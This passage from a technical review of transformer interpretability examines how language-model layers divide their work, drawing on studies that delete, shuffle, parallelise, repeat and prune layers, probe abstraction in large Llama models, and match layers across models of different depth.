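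*Calibration Across Layers* (2025) also supports a separate late phase. It examined several open models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and found a phase in the upper layers where the model adjusts its confidence after it has settled on an answer. Shifting the residual stream along one low-dimensional direction brought the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy without reducing that accuracy. But correcting overconfidence would require the model to spread its probability more widely, which is the opposite of sharpening. The NeurIPS version of Lad and colleagues' paper calls the final stage "residual calibration", which allows for changes in both directions, instead of "residual sharpening".

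Suppressor heads fit the proposed position better in GPT-2 small than in three Pythia models. GPT-2 small's negative name movers are in its last two layers, but the strongest suppressing heads in the Pythia models are well before the rise in suppression neurons. Attention heads can therefore begin suppressing tokens while, according to the four-stage hypothesis, the model is still forming its prediction. Suppressor heads and suppression neurons need not occur at the same depth, because the heads respond to tokens in the context, while a neuron can lower the probability of tokens that never appeared there.

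### How far the interventions support four stages

The damage curves from deletions and swaps divide the stack into at most three regions: a fragile beginning, a tolerant middle and, in some models, a fragile end. Feature engineering and prediction ensembling both lie in the tolerant middle, so the curves do not separate them. The evidence for a boundary between these two stages comes from the cosine similarities in two models, the Word-in-Context accuracy and the neuron counts. The damage at either end also does not show what the layers there do, and the names of the stages come from the other measurements.

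The middle layers could tolerate deletions and swaps even if the model had no stages. Lad and colleagues attribute this tolerance partly to the residual stream, which lets several routes through the model contribute to the same output, so losing one does little harm. If they are right, two middle layers could do quite different things and both be easy to remove. Self-repair can also make a layer easy to remove, even one the intact model uses, because later heads can compensate for its absence.

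Zero ablation can also overstate a layer's importance, because some of the damage may come from giving the remaining layers inputs unlike any in training, rather than from the loss of information. Replacing the layer's output with its average would help distinguish the two effects. Deleting a single layer also shows little about how the layers depend on each other as a group. Testing that requires changing many layers at once.

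Averaging over tokens can hide a layer's importance. If a model needed a layer for only 5% of its predictions, such as those that depend on a repeated name, deleting it would leave 95% of predictions unchanged, which is at the top of the reported range. Averages can also make a sequence look more orderly than it is. BERT's probes followed the standard order on average but not for "Toronto", and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that individual tokens may take different paths through their stages.

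They also acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. In the Phi models, for example, the same layers contain many prediction neurons and many suppression neurons. In shallow models, the last stage is hard to separate because the final 10% of a 12-layer model is about one layer. Such loose boundaries make the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to refute. It would count against the hypothesis if prediction neurons peaked before Word-in-Context accuracy did, or if a well-trained model had no late rise in suppression neurons. It is less clear how much a boundary could move between models before the stages stopped being the same. Csordás and colleagues found a single clear transition near the middle of the stack, whereas four stages imply three transitions. The NeurIPS abstract calls the four stages a hypothesis, while an earlier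 version called them a framework.

The choice of models limits what the study can show about depth. Only the GPT-2 family covers a wide range, from 12 to 48 layers, while the Pythia and Phi models have either 24 or 32. No model in the interventions has more than 6.9 billion parameters. The similar curves when plotted against relative depth are good evidence that the pattern scales with depth within this range, but larger models could organise their layers differently.

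### Two peaks of abstraction in 80-layer models

Larger models do seem to differ in at least one respect. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, compared the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, which is also in Lad and colleagues' set, with the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. Bogdan gave the models short texts and trained linear classifiers on what each layer held or wrote. The texts were of three kinds:

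- For single objects, such as "An apple", the classifier had to identify a property, for example whether the object is edible.
- For pairs such as "A church and organ", it had to tell whether or how strongly the two items are related. Some versions asked how likely an object was to appear in a scene, or whether an animal would eat a food.
- For analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", it had to tell valid ones from invalid ones. In the harder version, the last two objects traded places, so that each pair still made sense and only the comparison failed.

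In the small model, accuracy peaked in later layers as the texts grew more complex. The large model had two separate peaks for both relations and analogies.

| What the classifier read | Llama 3.2 3B, layers of 28 | Relative depth | Llama 3.3 70B, layers of 80 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property of one object | 2 to 7 | 0.07 to 0.26 | – | – |
| Relation between two items | 8 to 12 | 0.30 to 0.44 | 12 to 16 and 25 to 33 | 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.32 to 0.42 |
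| Analogy between four objects | 10 to 15 | 0.37 to 0.56 | 12 to 16 and 25 to 33 | 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.32 to 0.42 |

The large model's early peak is close to the small model's peaks in layer number, while its later peak is close to them in relative depth. Neither measure alone describes where both of the large model's peaks fall. The match may also be a coincidence, since only two models were compared.

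To look for an explanation, Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated text after each short phrase and read the model's vectors at the last word. The classifiers still recovered information about the opening phrase, but did best in deeper layers. In the large model, this information rose during the dip between the two peaks and was strongest in the residual stream around layer 35. Bogdan offers two speculative explanations. The model may have two hierarchies, one that builds up the meaning of a phrase and another that uses that meaning to represent the wider context. Or it may use the wider context to update the local meaning it formed at the first peak.

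The experiment also weakens the idea that deeper layers are always more abstract. After the filler text, deep layers held simple facts about the opening words, such as whether two objects were related, even though nothing in the rest of the passage made those facts relevant.

Both peaks lie in the first half of the layers, within what Lad and colleagues would call feature engineering. The finding therefore does not rule out four broad stages, but it conflicts with a single gradual build-up during feature engineering. The single peak in the middle layers in the Word-in-Context tests may hold only for smaller models or for that task. Like all probes, the classifiers show that a layer contains information but not that the model uses it there. The 70B model, unlike the 3B model, had also been trained to follow instructions, so size is not the only difference between them.

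In the large model, the attention sublayers alternated from about layer 40 to layer 70, with one writing a good deal of information about the relation or analogy and the next writing little. The same layers tended to be high or low across experiments, which suggests that neighbouring layers have consistently different roles. The small model's attention outputs also rose and fell from layer to layer, but the high and low layers differed between experiments. If neighbouring layers in large models specialise like this, they may be less interchangeable than the ones Lad and colleagues swapped. However, later layers would still receive both contributions after a swap, so it would not necessarily do more damage.

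The double peak also appeared in Qwen2.5 72B but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a 236-billion-parameter model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. So not all large models have it. The two models that show it both have 80 layers, so we can't tell from them whether the peaks in a model of a different depth would stay at the same layer numbers or at the same fractions of total depth.

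## Skipping, reordering and removing many layers at once

Lad and colleagues tested single deletions and swaps. Changing a long stretch of layers at once leaves fewer intact layers to compensate, so it is a stronger test of whether the middle layers are interchangeable.

The method comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted and reordered the blocks of a trained 110-layer image classifier in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). Each of its 54 blocks adds its output to a running vector, as a transformer layer does. Deleting any one block barely changed the error, except for a few that shrink the image. Deleting any one layer of VGG, an older design without these additive connections, reduced its performance to chance.

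Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting paths. Information can pass through each block or bypass it, so 54 blocks offer 2^54 paths from input to output, while VGG has only one. Deleting ten blocks left 2^44 paths, about a thousandth of the total, but the network misclassified only about 20% of images. The error also rose gradually as they swapped more random pairs of blocks.

An image classifier tolerates these changes even though it has no stages of language processing, so comparing different kinds of change in the same language model is more informative.

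### Six ways to run the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made this comparison on two older models, the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and the 24-layer BERT-Large. They altered a stretch of middle layers in each model, gradually widening it, and left the layers at both ends unchanged. They did not retrain Llama 2, but they fine-tuned BERT because its benchmarks require it.

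For Llama 2, they used five benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, ARC for science questions, LAMBADA for predicting a word, and GSM8K for math word problems. They rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the intact model as 1, then took the median. The table ranks the variants from least to most harmful in Llama 2.

| Rank | Variant | What happens to the middle layers |
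|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looped parallel | All run on the same input; their average output goes back in as the next input, for three rounds |
| 2 | Random order | They run in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
| 3 | Reverse order | They run from last to first |
| 4 | Parallel | All run once on the same input, and the model averages their outputs |
| 5 | Skip | None of them run |
| 6 | Middle repeat | Copies of the centre layer replace them |

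BERT-Large had the same best and worst variants. In both models, performance fell gradually under most variants as more layers were altered, but repeating the centre layer soon brought it down to chance.

In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) tried similar operations on Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 6.2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.2 equally likely tokens.

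| Operation | Layers affected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.2 |
| Shuffle | 15 to 25 | 9.1 |
| Run all in parallel | 17 to 27 | 9.3 |
| Run neighbours in parallel pairs | 4 to 29 | 9.1 |

These losses are moderate. At a perplexity of 9.1, the typical probability of the correct token is 11%, down from 16% in the intact model. The model could lose only a few neighbouring layers before perplexity rose significantly. Merging layers by averaging their weights worked no better than deleting them.

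Running adjacent layers in parallel pairs across most of the stack reduced performance no more than shuffling about ten layers did. In a pair, the second layer misses only the first layer's output and still receives everything from earlier pairs. Groups of three worked less well. The broad order of the layers therefore seems to matter more than the order of neighbours, which agrees with the mild effect of swapping adjacent layers.

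### Why shuffling beats skipping

A shuffled layer can still write something useful even though its input comes from the wrong layer, whereas a skipped layer contributes nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation, meaning that each can read what the others write to the residual stream. When they compared the stream at different depths of Llama 2 13B by cosine similarity, the layers fell into about four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a large middle group, and the last layer or two.

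Shuffling breaks some dependencies between layers. If one layer needs another's output, a random order keeps the two in sequence half the time, and a chain of four layers stays in sequence only one time in 24. Reversal does more harm, which Sun and colleagues explain by noting that it puts every pair in the wrong order. A chain like GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit would rarely still work after a shuffle if it lay entirely within the shuffled layers, unless several heads could perform each step. Performance fell gradually, which suggests either that most of these benchmarks seldom need such chains in the middle layers or that the models have enough redundant heads to complete them. The experiments did not trace individual heads, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

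Reversing a transformer's layers can reduce accuracy less than shuffling them. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reordered the layers of transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, accuracy was 0.806 in the learned order, 0.682 in reverse and 0.650 when shuffled. Reversal leaves no pair of layers in the right order, while a random shuffle leaves about half of them, so accuracy must depend on more than the number of correctly ordered pairs.

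Sensitivity to order also varies between language models of the same depth. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B all have 32 layers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Mistral behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia's performance fell more, especially when layers were reordered.

A transformer can also learn to work without a fixed layer order. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a model that chooses the order of its layers for each input. After training on text, it performed competitively with the three baselines, and the order it chose varied with language and script. A conventional model therefore comes to rely on one order through training, not because the architecture requires it.

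### Why the parallel block benefits from looping

Simple arithmetic may explain part of the ranking. If f₁ to f_M are the updates that M middle layers would add to the stream h, averaging their outputs gives

h + (1/M) × Σ fᵢ(h)

In a normal run, the layers' updates add up in full. Averaging the updates of M parallel layers keeps only about 1/M of their total, and each further loop adds another share. This would explain why the best number of loops rose roughly in proportion to M. Sun and colleagues instead suggest that some layers may need a second pass because they contribute only after other layers have supplied the input they respond to.

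Calvo González and colleagues ran layers in parallel and added their updates in full instead of averaging them. This raised perplexity about as much as shuffling a similar stretch of layers, while in Sun and colleagues' tests the averaged version did worse than shuffling. The difference supports the arithmetic explanation, although the two studies used different measures and stretches of layers.

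### Why repeating one layer is worst

Replacing the middle layers with copies of one of them did more damage than removing them. The middle layers therefore seem to share a representation but do different things to it.

To see why the copies do so much harm, Sun and colleagues compared skipping five middle layers of Llama 2 7B with replacing them with copies of the centre layer. After skipping, the residual stream's pattern of similarity across depth stayed much the same as in the intact model. With the copies, the stream drifted away from the shared representation, and its variance grew sharply in the last two layers. The copies apparently kept pushing the stream in the same direction until later layers could no longer use it. The earlier experiment, which ran an image classifier's last block 20 extra times, reduced this risk by scaling down the block's output.

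Repeating layers does less harm when every layer still runs than when copies of one layer replace many different ones. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues kept every layer of Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 36 layers, and repeated each possible block of neighbouring layers once. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised the model's accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Sun and colleagues also kept every layer in Llama 2 7B, but found no gain from running layers two or three times.

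*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two ways of altering a pair of layers. Replacement copies one layer's weights over the other's, so one layer's function is lost, while interchange swaps their positions, so both still run. Interchange never did more harm than replacement in any model tested, which matches the advantage of shuffling layers over repeating them.

However, the effect of replacing one layer with another depends on the model. In GPT-2 medium, 98 of the 276 pairs gave a KL divergence below 0.10, and most of the closest pairs were in layers 4 to 8. In Qwen3-8B, the average KL divergence for neighbouring layers was 1.13, using the more harmful direction of replacement for each pair. Some middle layers in GPT-2 medium can therefore replace each other, while Qwen3-8B's layers seem more distinct.

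The gap between replacement and interchange grew during the training of Pythia 410M and 1.4B, which could mean that the layers became more specialised. But an untrained model's predictions are close to uniform, so almost any change to its layers would produce a small divergence.

### How the groups grow with depth

Sun and colleagues repeated the skipping experiment on Llama 2 13B and 70B, which have 40 and 80 layers. Performance fell at a similar rate in all three Llama 2 models as the percentage of skipped layers increased. This supports the claim that the middle layers that tolerate skipping make up a constant fraction of a model's depth. If every model instead had five essential layers at each end, the 32-layer model could lose 69% of its layers before losing an essential one, and the 80-layer model could lose 88%.

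The size of each group is less certain. Measured by cosine similarity, the beginning group has two layers in Llama 2 7B and three in the 13B model. For Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues conclude that the beginning and middle groups grow in proportion to total depth, while the ending group stays at one layer. But they also report, from the same measurements, that the beginning group's share of layers shrinks in larger models. If so, this group grows with total depth but less than proportionally, much like the depth at which induction heads appear.

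The one-layer ending is shorter than the final stage that Lad and colleagues propose, which would cover the last 10% of layers, or about three of the 32 in Pythia 6.9B. The two studies measure different things, though, since a group of layers can have similar residual streams while the function of their neurons changes from layer to layer.

The reordering experiments are also relevant to the proposed boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, which lies near the middle of the network. Sun and colleagues always altered a stretch of layers around the centre, so shuffling moved layers across that boundary. If the boundary were sharp, performance should have dropped abruptly, but it declined gradually. This is evidence against a strict division at the midpoint, though the layers' function could still change slowly with depth.

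### Arithmetic depends on the middle layers

Scores fell most steeply on GSM8K and ARC under most variants. When layers ran in parallel, the decline was gradual on every benchmark except GSM8K. Common-sense benchmarks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande were less sensitive.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a question asked for the total cost of several items of clothing. The intact Llama 2 7B correctly calculated 16.50 × 3 as 49.50. With a few middle layers running in parallel, the model still wrote the correct multiplication but gave the wrong answer, 50.50.

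Sun and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning needs certain operations to happen in order within a single pass through the model, which would limit how interchangeable the middle layers are. But GSM8K also requires a long written answer, in which one wrong number can make everything after it wrong. The other benchmarks require only choosing an option or predicting a word. GSM8K results alone therefore can't show whether the difficulty is with arithmetic or with long answers.

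### Removing the deeper layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers permanently. They tested seven models that are now old: three from the Llama 2 family, early Qwen models, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. Their method assumes that a block is safe to remove if the residual stream points in nearly the same direction before and after it. To remove n layers:

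1. They ran the model on sample texts and measured the angle between the stream entering layer ℓ and the stream entering layer ℓ + n, for every possible ℓ.
2. They removed the n layers for which this angle was smallest and connected the two ends.
3. In most tests, they fine-tuned the shortened model briefly on ordinary web text, a step they call healing.

The angular distance is

d = (1/π) × arccos( x(ℓ) · x(ℓ+n) / (‖x(ℓ)‖ × ‖x(ℓ+n)‖) )

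where x(ℓ) is the stream at the last token of the text. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers used only the last token because it is the only position that can draw on the whole text.

The best blocks to remove were usually deep in the model but did not include the last layer. As the researchers removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat, then dropped suddenly to chance. The fraction of layers they could remove before the drop varied across model families, at about 45% to 55% in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Among the models with 32 layers, that is about 14 to 18 layers in Llama 2 7B, 11 in Mistral 7B and 8 in Phi-2.

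Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that keeps the last layer and removes the ones just before it. This worked badly without healing, but with healing it worked almost as well as the angular method. In Llama 2 70B, removing 40% of the layers by this rule takes out layers 47 to 78, or relative depths of 0.59 to 0.99. This range covers most of the region where Lad and colleagues place prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. Yet the healed model answered most of the MMLU questions that the intact model could.

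The result fits Todd and colleagues' finding that adding a task vector to the same model stops having an effect at about layer 48. The model's answer may already be fixed by that point, at least when there are only four options. However, healing lets the remaining layers adapt, so the experiment doesn't show that the late layers are unused in the intact model.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, uses a similar score. It rates each layer separately by 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output across all tokens, then removes the layers with the lowest scores. Unlike the angular method, this can select layers that are not next to each other. Removing 27% of Llama 2 7B's parameters this way, without fine-tuning, lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

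Men and colleagues also examined why the last layer matters. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only its attention raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP works as part of the output classifier. This fits the rise in suppression neurons in late layers, since those neurons are also in the MLPs. The small effect of removing attention suggests that heads in the last layer, where GPT-2 small has one of its negative name movers, do little for average predictions in Llama 2 7B.

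Attention sinks may help explain why other late layers are easy to remove. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heads that attend mostly to the start-of-text token are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing these heads leaves accuracy close to normal.

### Questions that need the late layers

Much of the damage does not show up in multiple-choice accuracy. In Gromov and colleagues' experiments, the loss on web text rose steadily with every layer removed, even after healing, and did not jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag also began to fall as soon as the researchers removed any layers.

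They considered whether late layers might be needed for reasoning or for any answer that takes many tokens to write. To separate these explanations, they had the shortened model write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering. Accuracy stayed fairly flat, which favours the reasoning explanation. But the intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so it had less accuracy to lose.

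Tests on newer models give the second explanation more support. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the resulting models on MMLU in several ways. When the scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large losses. The models and the benchmark were the same, so the apparent importance of late layers depended on the scoring.

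Removing layers reduces accuracy more when answers are longer. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B in the order given by ShortGPT's score. Accuracy on MMLU declined slowly, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve, was close to zero once 10% of the layers (about four of 36) were gone. In their detailed tests, removing one layer left most of the benefit of longer reasoning, but removing two or three eliminated it. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions did not restore it.

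Some shortened models kept repeating themselves. One 7-billion-parameter model with a single layer removed correctly identified the prime number 17 but then restated the same fact about it until it ran out of space. A small increase in such errors hardly affects a one-letter answer but can ruin a solution that is thousands of tokens long.

Output length is only part of the explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 short problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing single layers near the middle still greatly reduced accuracy. Together with the clothing example from Llama 2, this suggests that some middle layers do arithmetic that other layers cannot do.

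Fine-tuning only partly restores the performance lost by removing layers. Shrestha and colleagues removed 25% of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned the shortened model on the intact model's answers. It kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% on tasks that require written answers. They then trained shortened models specifically for GSM8K.

| Model | Intact | Shortened | After training for GSM8K |
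|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Longer training after layers are removed does not necessarily restore the lost performance. A publicly released version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed kept only 49% of the original model's GSM8K performance, despite further training on about 94 billion tokens. The removed layers evidently did something that the remaining layers could not easily relearn.

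These results show that different layers matter for different tasks, but they do not show that a given task depends on the same depth in every model. Shrestha and colleagues found that arithmetic failed most often when they removed deeper layers from Qwen2.5 7B or middle layers from Llama 3.1 8B. Song and colleagues found that layers 6, 23 and 35 of Qwen3-8B, at relative depths of 0.17, 0.66 and 1.00, were especially important for GSM8K.

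Removing any one of certain heads from layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, reduced GSM8K accuracy by about 60 percentage points. In Llama 2 7B, by contrast, removing the last layer's entire attention sublayer hardly changed perplexity. Accuracy and perplexity may respond differently, but Venkatesh also found that the most important head for the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5 0.5B was in the last layer.

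Looking up information in the prompt depends on earlier layers. Song and colleagues asked models to find the value paired with a given key. Llama 3.1 8B failed only when they removed one of its first few layers. The older LLaMA 7B was also sensitive to removing layers 8 and 10, at relative depths of 0.26 and 0.32, and removing single heads in layer 8 lowered its accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Deep models have many of their induction heads in this early-middle region, and the task resembles induction, but they did not test whether the layer 8 heads were induction heads.

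### How the measure changes which layers look removable

A layer can be important even if it barely changes the residual stream's direction. The stream grows as layers add to it, so an update of the same size turns it less in later layers. A small change can also be amplified by the layers that follow. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing the layer that changes the stream's direction least can reduce a transformer's accuracy from perfect to zero.

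Cosine similarity can also misjudge a layer's importance in trained models, though less severely. Layer 16 of an OLMo model looks unimportant by this measure, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. The correlation between cosine scores and the effect of removing a layer was moderate in a Pythia model (−0.46) and weak in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15).

Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama 3 8B by how much accuracy on HellaSwag fell when each one was removed. Using this ranking, they could remove 22% of the layers, about seven of 32, and keep accuracy above 75%. The immediate decline that Gromov and colleagues saw on HellaSwag may therefore partly reflect which layers they removed. HellaSwag is also a doubtful test of reasoning, since Sun and colleagues count it among the tasks that depend least on layer order.

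Removing a layer can greatly reduce accuracy on one task but barely affect another. Removing layer 14 from OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics instructions but only 1% on a set of coding instructions. Removing layer 23 from Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics set by about 25% and lowered it on the coding set by 6%.

In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing which layers to remove from Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. They removed mostly neighbouring layers from the middle to late part of the stack when trying to preserve perplexity on web text, and more scattered layers when trying to preserve answers to common-sense questions. The table shows the result of removing seven layers by each criterion, without fine-tuning. Accuracy is the average over six common-sense and question-answering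 benchmarks, on which guessing would give about 38%.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, intact | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| Perplexity, layers chosen by perplexity | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| Perplexity, layers chosen by task | 110.9 | 4,883 |
| Accuracy, intact | 75.9% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy, layers chosen by task | 62.5% | 55.4% |

The shortened Qwen3-8B has a perplexity of 4,883, so it can barely predict ordinary text, yet it still chooses the right answer much more often than chance. A model can therefore keep a multiple-choice score well above chance after losing most of its ability to predict text. The late block that Gromov and colleagues found removable is only one of several possible answers to which layers a model can spare.

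The ranking of layers by importance is more stable across training than across tasks. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped one layer at a time in five models at five points in training. The median correlation between layer rankings was 0.91 for neighbouring points and 0.68 for the first and last.

Qwen3-8B also shows some boundaries that hold for more than one kind of change. Westerhoff and colleagues skipped or repeated blocks of layers, and accuracy collapsed whenever a block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping blocks after a second boundary, near layer 25, did little harm. The two boundaries, at relative depths of 0.17 and 0.71, match changes in the similarity of the layers' predictions. But the test used MMLU-Pro questions, and Song and colleagues found that the same model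 needs its last layer for GSM8K.

The newer experiments on reasoning mostly use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no more than 36 layers. They show that the older results depend heavily on the task, but they don't test whether the layers needed for arithmetic or long reasoning stay at the same relative depth in a much deeper model.

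## Matching the layers of a shallow model to those of a deep one

Deleting or shuffling layers shows what a single model can do without, but not whether layer 14 of a 28-layer model corresponds to layer 14 of a 48-layer model, to layer 24 at the same relative depth, or to no layer at all. Csordás and colleagues tested this by predicting a deep model's residual stream from a shallow model's.

### Linear maps between two Qwen2.5 models

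The shallow model was Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and the deep one was Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. They use the same tokeniser, so each token of a text has a vector in both. For every pair of layers, the researchers trained a linear map F that takes the shallow model's stream at layer m, s(m), and predicts the deep model's stream at layer l, d(l). They scored each map by its relative error:

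‖d(l) − F(s(m))‖ / ‖d(l)‖

The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a map that always outputs zeros. The 28 × 48 layer pairs required 1,344 maps and 80 GPU-days.

If the absolute-layer claim is right, the first 28 layers of the deep 14B model should match those of the shallow 1.5B model one for one, and the other 20 should be hard to predict. If the constant-fraction claim is right, the best matches should be at equal fractions of depth. The errors formed a clear diagonal at equal fractions, so layer 14 of the 1.5B model pairs with about layer 24 of the 14B model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the 14B model is more likely a stretched-out version of the 1.5B model than one that does entirely new computation.

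This result supports the constant-fraction claim more directly than any measurement within a single model. But the researchers acknowledge that it comes from one pair of models, and they give no figure for how closely the best matches follow the diagonal. Some ranges of layers were also easier to predict than others.

### Shared ends and the route between them

Part of the diagonal could arise because both models' residual streams start from an embedding of the same token and end as a prediction of the same next token. The early layers of the two models would then match each other, and so would the late layers, even if the middle layers did quite different things.

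Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, provide evidence against this explanation. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models from five developers, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and recorded the stream at the last token after every layer. For each text at each layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. The similarity of two layers is the average share of these ten neighbours that they have in common. Two unrelated layers would share about 0.5%.

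In one example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B agreed on seven of a text's ten neighbours, and layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model agreed on six. Layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had no neighbours in common for that text, so the agreement can't come from one obvious grouping that every layer reproduces. Across all the models, the middle layers had counterparts as similar as those of the first and last layers, whereas similarity should dip in the middle if the models agreed only because of constraints at the two ends.

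The most similar layers were at roughly proportional depths in every pair of models. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so the first match in the example is between relative depths of about 0.3 and 0.5. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B with the 32-layer Mistral 7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of Llama corresponded to a few in Mistral. The late layers were all fairly similar. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs about the same number of layers to parse its input, and that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match with little compression.

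That suggestion is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. If layer 15 of the 80-layer model matched layer 15 of the 32-layer model, their relative depths would be about 0.2 and 0.5. The suggested match does resemble two other findings. Induction heads sit at a smaller fraction of depth in deep models than in shallow ones, and Bogdan found an early peak of abstraction at similar layer numbers in a 28-layer and an 80-layer model.

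Wolfram and Schein's statistical test can't show which description is better. It compares layer pairs near the diagonal with all other layer pairs, and those near the diagonal were more similar for every two models (p below 0.005). But for models of 80 and 32 layers, the band counted as near the diagonal is wide. For layer 10 of the smaller model, it runs from layer 10 to layer 58 of the larger one, so it includes both the layer with the same number and the layer at the same fraction of the depth, near layer 25.

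The diagonal also depends on the text. It was weaker when one model read English books and the other read German translations. When the researchers compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version, the late layers matched on web text but much less on prompts containing instructions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which reviews earlier comparisons, likewise concludes that language models often align by relative depth but that architecture, training objective and fine-tuning matter substantially.

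### Matching streams and matching heads

Even an exact diagonal would not show that heads of the same type sit at the same fraction of depth, because a head's output stays in the residual stream. If an induction head in layer 5 of one model writes the same information as one in layer 12 of another, a linear map can recover it from any later layers of the two models. The map shows what information is present at a layer but not which layer wrote it. The error also covers the whole vector, and a single head writes to only a small part of it, so a head could move by several layers and hardly change the error.

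For GPT-2, we can compare the two kinds of evidence. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) matched the stream entering one layer of a small model to the layer of a larger model from the same family whose stream correlated with it best. The last column below shows which layer of the larger model is at the same fraction of depth. It gives two layers because the fraction can be calculated from the number of layers already run or from the layer's index.

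| Models (layers) | Layer in the smaller model | Best match in the larger model | Match at an equal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (6) and 160M (12) | 3 (0.60) | 4 (0.36) | 6 or 7 |
| GPT-2 small (12) and medium (24) | 6 (0.55) | 10 (0.43) | 12 or 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B (26) and 9B (42) | 20 (0.80) | 33 (0.80) | 32 or 33 |

The Gemma match is almost exactly proportional. In the other two pairs, the match is at a higher layer number but a smaller fraction of depth. Most head types in the indirect-object circuit also shifted this way between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, so the stream and head results are consistent in this case. The table gives only one layer per pair, so it can't show whether the other layers follow the same pattern.

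Chen and colleagues also tested whether the larger model could use the translated stream. In a technique called stitching, they ran the first layers of the small model, applied a linear map with a constant offset, and let the upper layers of the large model finish the prediction. The combination of GPT-2 small and medium had a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) but worse than GPT-2 medium (2.77). The upper layers of GPT-2 medium can therefore use the output of GPT-2 small's lower layers, but they can't add what that output lacks. The Gemma combination did worse than either model alone, with a loss of 3.28 against 2.52 and 2.36, even though the two layers joined were at the same fraction of depth in their models.

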